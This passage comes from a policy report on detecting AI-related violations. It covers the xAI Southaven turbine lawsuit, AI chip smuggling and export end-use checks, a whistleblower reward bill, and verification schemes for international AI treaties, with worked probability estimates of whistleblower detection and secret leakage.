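Whether xAI had broken the law depended on what counts as a mobile machine, which no camera could establish. The Southaven turbines sit on trailers, and Mississippi's regulator still says they comply with state rules. The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security and that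 the federal government could end such lawsuits. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October.

On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) notes that the complaint's figures remain allegations. The ruling removed xAI's main legal defence but did not decide the case, and the judge had not yet ruled on whether to order the turbines shut down. In August the company promised to replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year. The regulator has let it run some of them five months beyond their usual 12-month limit because the permanent ones are late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*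 (2026).

The observers were therefore right about the turbines, but this did little to limit how many there were. The number at Southaven more than doubled between the NAACP's complaint and October.

### End-use checks on exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China because it fears China will use them for weapons and military research. Smugglers can evade the controls by buying chips through a company in a third country and sending them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, tries to prevent this with end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and whether the goods are where it said they would be.

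The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. The findings of a bill reproduced on Congress.wiki put the number of officers at 11 in 2025, while Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted to go from 12 to 30, according to Axios (2025). With 12 officers, each would have made an average of about 135 checks that year, or nearly three a week. They often cover several countries and must also check exports such as aircraft parts and machine tools.

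A successful visit shows that the servers were in the right building that day. The buyer could move them a week later, or a Chinese company could rent them over the internet where they are. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An officer enforcing that rule would need to see the operator's customer records as well as its machines.

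A failed visit can also be misleading, because the buyer may have moved offices or given the officer's driver a bad address. According to the same bill, failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put innocent companies on watch lists or deny them export privileges. An honest reseller can lose its business as a result.

Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement, testified to a House subcommittee in February that his unit's resources were "spread thin". In July Kessler called the unit overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million for BIS, according to Legis1. At the same hearing officials confirmed that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun to reach China legally. Someone who sees H200s in a Chinese data centre can therefore no longer assume they were smuggled.

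### Tips and the number of smuggled chips

BIS also depends on people who find evidence while doing other work. An independent firm exposed the largest known violation when it took apart a chip from the Chinese technology company Huawei and recognised that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the silicon. *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips. The brief estimates that Huawei could make more than a million Ascend 910C processors from them. Visiting warehouses would not have exposed the violation, because the evidence was inside the finished product.

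In July 2025 the *Financial Times* estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It had examined sales contracts and company filings and spoken to people with direct knowledge of the deals. If each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that would be about 20,000 chips.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had published a wider estimate the month before, in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. They drew on press investigations and other public evidence. The range is wide because they had to guess at deals nobody had reported, so the median alone makes the quantity seem much better known than it is.

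IAPS writes that smugglers probably took "hundreds of thousands" of chips into China over two years. Grunewald has worked there, so its figure does not independently confirm his estimate. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the office of Senator Mike Rounds has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. Together these deals would exceed $800 million, and unknown networks could add to that total.

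In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged a bigger scheme, charging three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 50,000 chips, five times the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024. The periods differ, but if the charge is true, the lowest estimates seem too low.

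### How two cases came to light

In early 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore authorities arrested three men over AI servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors charged them with fraud for misleading suppliers about where the servers would end up. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said at the time that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. The tip was enough to start an investigation, and records could then show what the men had told their suppliers. It was harder to establish that the chips had reached China, which was what mattered to the US government.

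In August 2025 federal prosecutors in California charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with illegally exporting AI chips to China. The complaint cites an end-use check on servers worth about $28 million, which the company had said were for a customer in Singapore. An American export control officer there could not confirm that the servers had arrived, and the customer was not at the address given.

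The officer's visit alone did not prove smuggling, because badly kept address records could also have explained what the officer found. The prosecutors also had export records of at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and records of payments that came from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the supposed buyers. Both kinds of record were independent of the visit, and the payments are especially hard to explain if the sales were genuine. The case does not show whether the visit started the investigation or confirmed an existing suspicion.

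The origins of other American cases are less clear. Peters cited arrests and indictments in Texas and Florida as successes without explaining what led investigators to them. Agencies have good reason to protect informants and methods, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from comparing how many cases come from visits, tips or shipping data. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived people who came to inspect the servers, so those inspections may have delayed discovery by giving false reassurance.

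### Why turbines were easier to find than chips

| Case | What outsiders could notice | Who noticed, and why | Follow-up | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis turbines | Rows of large machines | Residents, worried about their air | SELC's records request, flights and legal action | Under two months for the turbines; ten months for their number |
| Southaven turbines | Noise | Neighbours who had to live with it | Thermal images and a federal lawsuit | Within about four months of the first installation |
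| Huawei's dies | Markings and design inside a chip | A firm that takes chips apart for a living | American investigation of TSMC | After more than 2.9 million dies |
| Singapore servers | Almost nothing | An anonymous informant; motive unknown | Arrests and fraud charges | After $390 million worth of servers |
| California exports | A missing customer | An officer whose job was to look | Search of export and payment records | Charges nearly three years after the alleged exports began |

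The Memphis residents knew which building to watch and only had to establish how many turbines were there and how many were running, so the low base rates that cause trouble in a wide search hardly mattered. A customs officer looking for smuggled chips has to find a few shipments in a vast legal trade in electronics, where one packaged server looks much like another.

The residents also had a continuing reason to report, because they breathed the air and heard the noise every day. SELC turned their complaints into dated images and legal documents. A smuggled server does not harm people near the warehouse where it is kept. The people who could recognise it mostly sell, ship or install such equipment, and they may lose their income or face prosecution if they report it.

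Residents told SELC where to look, and SELC counted the turbines from camera images, much as photographic interpreters followed up reports from Normandy. SELC had money and staff for one site, whereas BIS must choose among leads from dozens of countries. The times in the table, like the figures on corporate fraud, cover only schemes that somebody discovered.

### Paying people to report smuggling

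The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would try to give insiders a stronger motive to report smuggling by offering rewards. Senators Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. A House committee had approved a companion bill the month before, but Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* showed no vote by the full House in June. The reward bill had still not become law in November, when lawmakers were trying to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of those three, the Chip Security Act, is also aimed at smuggling.

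Under the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, anyone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because most violations happen abroad. Informants could report anonymously, though BIS might require their names before paying them. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. To qualify for a reward, informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. BIS could bar people who repeatedly sent reports it did not believe.

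The reward depends on what BIS can collect. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever is greater. If a seller paid the full $20 million fine for a $10 million shipment, the informant could receive $2 million to $6 million. If BIS could recover only $200,000 from a small foreign reseller, the reward would be $20,000 to $60,000. IAPS, which supports the bill, accepts that informants would have little reason to report companies the United States cannot effectively fine, but says that major server makers and distributors have American assets and that even foreign companies often need access to American banks.

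The bill would forbid employers to punish informants and let dismissed informants sue for reinstatement and double back pay. An employee in California could use that protection, but a warehouse worker in Malaysia would struggle to enforce it and might care more about whether the smugglers could find out her name. The bill would also let BIS share identifying information with foreign police under whatever assurances of confidentiality it thought adequate.

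More tips could overwhelm a unit that already struggles to investigate its leads. IAPS argues that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context that save officers time, and that part of the fines could pay for the extra work. The time saving is plausible when someone hands over invoices, but less so for the many people who would have seen only an odd delivery. The 60-day deadline would apply to their reports too.

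The Treasury already rewards people who report money laundering and sanctions violations. Its programme can cover related smuggling, but a civil penalty from BIS alone does not qualify. A Justice Department pilot programme pays up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million in forfeited assets, and The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists it among the options for people reporting illegal technology exports. These rewards can take years to arrive. In October 2026 the Justice Department launched another programme, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as prosecutors bring charges, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026). It covers only fraud in health care and federal benefits, but a similar payment for smuggling tips might do more for a low-paid freight worker than a share of a fine that a foreign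 reseller may never pay.

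## Treaty proposals that rely on human reports, with a worked calculation

The American reward bill would help one government enforce its own export rules. Several groups of researchers have gone further, proposing agreements under which rival governments, mainly the United States and China, would limit the most advanced AI. The governments would not take each other's word that they were complying. In all the proposals, people help find violations as whistleblowers, interviewees, spies or inspectors, but most rely first on tracking chips.

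### What the proposals ask of people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what people could contribute. It describes six separate ways to check AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each could reveal a violation alone if governments developed it fully, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or is too easy to fool, so an early agreement would have to depend more on people.

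Melman expected informants to post letters. Baker and colleagues assume that a state may film its AI engineers at work and tamper with their computers, so they want engineers to report in person. The treaty would oblige a developer to send the relevant staff regularly to a nearby office that foreign inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not identify an informant. An inspector would ask each engineer whether the developer's official declarations matched what they knew of its work. An engineer could therefore expose a false declaration without having suspected it beforehand.

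The developer would not want foreigners to read those declarations because they could reveal its methods. Under one suggested arrangement, the engineer would read the parts that concern her on a supervised computer. An inspector and a representative of the developer would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The two sides would agree in advance what the inspector may ask.

Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, an engineer who is not on the approved list has to reveal to her employer that she wants to talk. The treaty would avoid this by having inspectors interview her whole team. But the developer would still draw up the list of relevant staff. Inspectors could check it against published papers and social media, but this would do little to identify missing engineers who had published nothing for years. Nor could inspectors ask to interview everyone at the largest suppliers, since TSMC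 and Amazon's cloud business have about 100,000 employees each.

Interviews could also catch people who intend to reveal nothing, because colleagues who have agreed on a lie may contradict each other about details. Intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the other state's consent. Baker and colleagues do not estimate how often any of these methods would succeed. They think it depends on how many people a violation requires, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. The number who would know varies with the violation:

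| Violation | People who might know about it |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a known project | Its researchers and engineers; officials who ordered the deception; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
| Secret use of a known data centre | The same groups, and the data centre's managers |
| Hidden data centre | The same groups, and builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

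The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, until somebody knows how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this purpose. It would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

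Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help find the chips, alongside supply records, power data and inspections. They would matter more for enforcing the treaty's ban on research that could make AI more capable without more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce this ban. After informally weighing costs and benefits, Scher ranks whistleblowers first for detecting secret projects and intelligence gathering second. He models rewards on the SEC's whistleblower programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants' families and running sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for an illegal project.

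Some of Scher's other ideas look weaker. He suggests that companies could have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research was taking place, but accepts that this would not stop a skilled violator. He lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He also suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee her interview, to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. If that government ran the secret project, she would have to expose it in front of its officials.

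In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other country's auditors can visit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, says controlling the supply would be easy and finding the existing chips only slightly harder.

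### Why most proposals begin with chips

Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so governments could estimate how many exist and ask each owner to show theirs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres partly for this reason. They also noted that an evader could link many smaller data centres to do the work of a large one. They still thought whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work and could be used to check a wider range of claims, from how a company trains its models to how many chips a factory makes.

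Gaps in an inventory are easier to see than gaps in testimony. If factories made 1,000 chips and inspectors find 990, the inspectors know that ten are missing. If no employee reports anything, there may be nothing to report, or employees may be staying silent out of loyalty or fear. But an inventory is only as accurate as its starting count, and estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken into China vary widely.

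An evader could also obey the limit at each site while breaking the rules overall. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates a network of small groups of chips, each below the limit of 16, that train one model together over the internet. MIRI then added a memory limit to its draft treaty. By its estimate, this nearly doubles the cost of such a network and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. Each extra site needs a technician to set it up and maintain it, so the memory limit also increases the number of potential informants.

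Secret research on algorithms needs far less equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, half the amount the draft treaty would let anyone own unmonitored. At one to two kilowatts a chip, eight chips need about as much power as one or two home car chargers. The Southaven turbines disturbed their neighbours, but a small research cluster would not, and satellite images would show only an ordinary building.

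Secret research would also have fewer witnesses than a hidden data centre. The data centre needs builders, guards and suppliers, but a small research team may need only its own members and a rented office. Equipment can hardly detect such research, so the treaty would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, even though few people could report it.

The inspectors would have some advantages. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test them. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this kind of research, so authorities could keep something like Rotblat's register of specialists. He also guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. The people who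 carried on might well be those with government backing. If AI systems took over the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any scientists, and a register would be much less useful.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimated how much China could cheat under Plan A. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both China and the United States carry out their parts competently. The forecasters are 80 per cent confident that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

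The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the low end is 12,500 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The project's median estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection.

Astral Codex Ten gives a similar-looking figure, with 98.5 per cent of chips located and 1.5 per cent hidden, but applies it to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5 per cent of its stock would be only 0.15 per cent of the world's.

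These numbers are forecasters' judgements, since no government has ever tried to account for every AI chip. Members of the project have said that they disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. American agencies might have several suggestive reports from drivers and electricians long before they met it, and after Iraq they would have reason to hesitate.

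Scher regards data centres unknown to the inspectors as the hardest problem for any such agreement. Inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find chips hidden elsewhere. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation. People who work at the hidden site could also report it, and they might have years to do so. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state using only the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

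### The chance of at least one report

One can estimate how likely someone is to report a hidden site by following a witness through the same steps as the refrigeration technician at the warehouse. The inputs below are invented because nobody has measured them for AI projects.

- The chance that a person connected with the site notices something relevant is 0.5.
- If she notices it, the chance that she recognises what it may mean is 0.3.
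- If she recognises it, the chance that she reports it is 0.05.
- If she reports it, the chance that her report reaches the centre with its meaning intact is 0.6.

The chance p that one person produces a usable report is the product of the four:

p = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0045

That is about 1 in 220. The chance that she produces no usable report is 1 − p, and the chance that none of N people does is (1 − p)^N if they act independently. The chance of at least one usable report is therefore:

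1 − (1 − p)^N

For 200 people this comes to about 59 per cent. The next table shows how the result changes when one input improves and the others stay the same.

| Improvement | p | At least one report from 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 59% |
| Reports never lose their meaning on the way | 0.0075 | 78% |
| Everyone notices something | 0.009 | 84% |
| Everyone who notices something recognises it | 0.015 | 95% |
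| One in five of those who recognise it report it, instead of one in 20 | 0.018 | 97% |

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any of them has the same effect. The chance of reporting is the lowest, so it has the most room to grow. If real values are similar, safe channels, asylum and rewards would increase detection more than better training or faster communications could, though rewards may also attract fabricated reports. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation.

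The number of people matters as much as their willingness. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers had listed for three models or model families, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. With the same invented p, the chance of at least one usable report would be 73 per cent for a group the size of GPT-4's, 91 per cent for Llama 3's and more than 99 per cent for Gemini's. But OpenAI listed only 85 people as core contributors to GPT-4, and the chance for a group of that size would be 32 per cent. The lists leave out builders and suppliers, who could also be witnesses. But a state running a secret project would choose loyal staff and tell most of them as little as possible.

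The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which frightened workers may not do. Suppose that half of all violators silence everyone on their sites, and that p doubles to 0.009 for the other half. The average person is as likely to report as before, but the chance of catching a violator falls to half of 84 per cent, or about 42 per cent. Adding witnesses could never raise it above 50 per cent, because nobody at the silenced sites would report. Satellite images, power records and inspections would help more there, since they do not depend on staff being willing to report.

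### What an accusation would be worth

A network that catches more than half of violators may still make accusations that are nearly always wrong. Suppose that a treaty covers 500 sites and that one of them hides a violation. Suppose also that each innocent site has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false report, through a mistake, a grudge or the hope of a reward. The network would then accuse about 25 of the 499 innocent sites, and it would accuse the guilty one 59 per cent of the time. The chance that an accused site is guilty is:

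0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

So about 2 per cent of the accused sites would be guilty. Very few unreliable people could cause a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If each site had 200 staff, it would be enough for about one person in 3,900 to send a false report.

Larger workforces make accusations less reliable. If each site had 1,000 staff with the same individual habits, the network would catch the violator 99 per cent of the time. It would also accuse about 113 innocent sites, and fewer than 1 per cent of its accusations would be right.

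Suppose a second, independent report of equal strength names the same site. The first report multiplied the odds of guilt by 0.59 ÷ 0.05, or about 12. The second multiplies them by 12 again, raising the chance of guilt to about 22 per cent. If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have arrived whether the site was guilty or not, so the chance stays at 2 per cent. An officer who mistook the copy for an independent report would overstate the chance of guilt almost tenfold.

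If an inspectorate acted only when two independent sources named the same site, it would wrongly accuse about one innocent site instead of 25, but it would catch the violator 35 per cent of the time instead of 59 per cent.

A 2 per cent chance of guilt could justify a visit, though not sanctions. Inspecting the 25 or so accused sites would take a twentieth of the work of inspecting all 500. The obstacle is more likely to be political, because nearly all the governments or companies that had to admit foreign inspectors would be innocent. Scher notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but that none has ever done so.

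### Whether large secrets must leak

MIRI argues that the hidden network would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that it would be impossible to guarantee that nobody would report it. That is hard to dispute, but an evader might accept good odds without a guarantee. A technician might also not know that there was anything to report, since each site would hold only a few chips that anyone could legally own. If 1,000 technicians each had a 0.03 chance of recognising what they saw, instead of 0.3, and the other invented inputs stayed the same, the chance of at least one usable report would be only 36 per cent.

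The physicist David Grimes tried to measure how quickly secrets leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were a hoax, were plausible. He built a model in which each conspirator has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in any period, by accident or on purpose, and he estimated its parameters from known scandals. As he restates it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), N conspirators together expose the secret at a rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N per period. If N stays constant, the chance of exposure within t periods is:

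1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

For a small group of discreet people, doubling either the number of people or the time therefore roughly doubles the chance of exposure. For very large groups the formula breaks down, because the rate can never exceed 1 per period. With a period of one year, the formula gives even a million careless conspirators a 37 per cent chance of keeping their secret for that year. The model is therefore least reliable for huge conspiracies, which are the ones people most often use it to dismiss.

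The original paper also contained an error. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, replaced two equations that were valid only for a constant number of conspirators. Grimes said his conclusions stood because they had assumed a constant number. Under the corrected equations, the chance of exposure always rises with time, as it should, since nobody can take back a leak.

The correction did not address the model's reliance on scandals that came to light. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten secret programmes run for up to ten years each, and that three come to light, after two, five and eight years. A researcher who knew only of those three would count three leaks in 15 programme-years, or one every five years. Including the other seven gives three leaks in 85 programme-years, or about one every 28. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a way to estimate the hidden cases for corporate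 fraud, but nobody has done the same for secret government programmes.

An estimate of leaks per person also depends on whom the researcher counts. Counting everyone who worked for an agency, when only a few knew the secret, makes people look more discreet than they are. This could offset some of the bias from using exposed cases, but nobody can say how much.

Grimes also assumes that people leak independently and that a secret is no more likely to leak in its tenth year than in its first. But one arrest can frighten everybody in a programme, and many people may lose their fear at the same time when a government weakens, as it had when Mirzayanov spoke out during the collapse of Soviet controls.

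Even an accurate estimate of how often secrets leak might not reassure a treaty inspectorate, because leaks can come too late. If a secret programme has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, the chance that it is exposed within 20 years is 64 per cent, so a historian could fairly say that most such secrets leak. The chance within two years is 10 per cent, so an inspectorate that needed to act by then would miss about nine programmes in ten. Vanunu's and Mirzayanov's disclosures would have come far too late for such an inspectorate.

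### Monitoring that also exposes secrets

More intrusive monitoring could shorten these delays, but governments may refuse it because it would expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) takes its main example from the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

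Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how its operator has connected them and how heavily it uses them. The answers would also show a rival how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did military work. Better analysis, much of it by AI, would help both inspectors and spies. A rival could also store the data and learn more from it years later with better tools.

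Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears espionage gives inspectors less information, so the other side is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of espionage. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

He writes mainly about data from machines, but human witnesses present the same problem. An engineer who can tell an inspector that a declaration is false may also know how the model works. After she spends half an hour in a foreign office, her employer cannot check what she said there. Her government would also suspect the inspectors of using the visits to recruit spies, which they might sometimes do.

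Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could verify what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they were not supposed to see. Experts would also test how much a rival could learn by combining many harmless answers. Baker and colleagues' hidden-screen arrangement does something similar for testimony, because the inspector learns whether a declaration is true without reading it. Daley cites work that reduced leaks of this kind in six limited checking tasks, but he regards this as unproven for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filtering would also not limit what spies learned elsewhere.

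Daley also wants to make it harder for opponents to exaggerate doubts. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side preferred the assumptions that suited it. Daley proposes that a panel both sides trust should test suggested ways of cheating under assumptions agreed in advance. It would publish its conclusions and margins of error, but keep sensitive methods secret so that evaders could not use them. Results from such tests could replace some of the invented inputs in the calculation. For example, researchers could send electricians into a mock data centre and count how many recognised it, though no exercise could reproduce the fear of prison that keeps people from reporting.

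Governments could start this work before they agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for such a long process, so Daley suggests short exercises, at first separate or unofficial, to measure what each method detects, what it reveals and how soon it gives warning. A report that arrives after a state has trained and copied a forbidden model comes too late to prevent anything.

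Daley thinks these measures would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. They also depend on both governments wanting to avoid surprises. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring.
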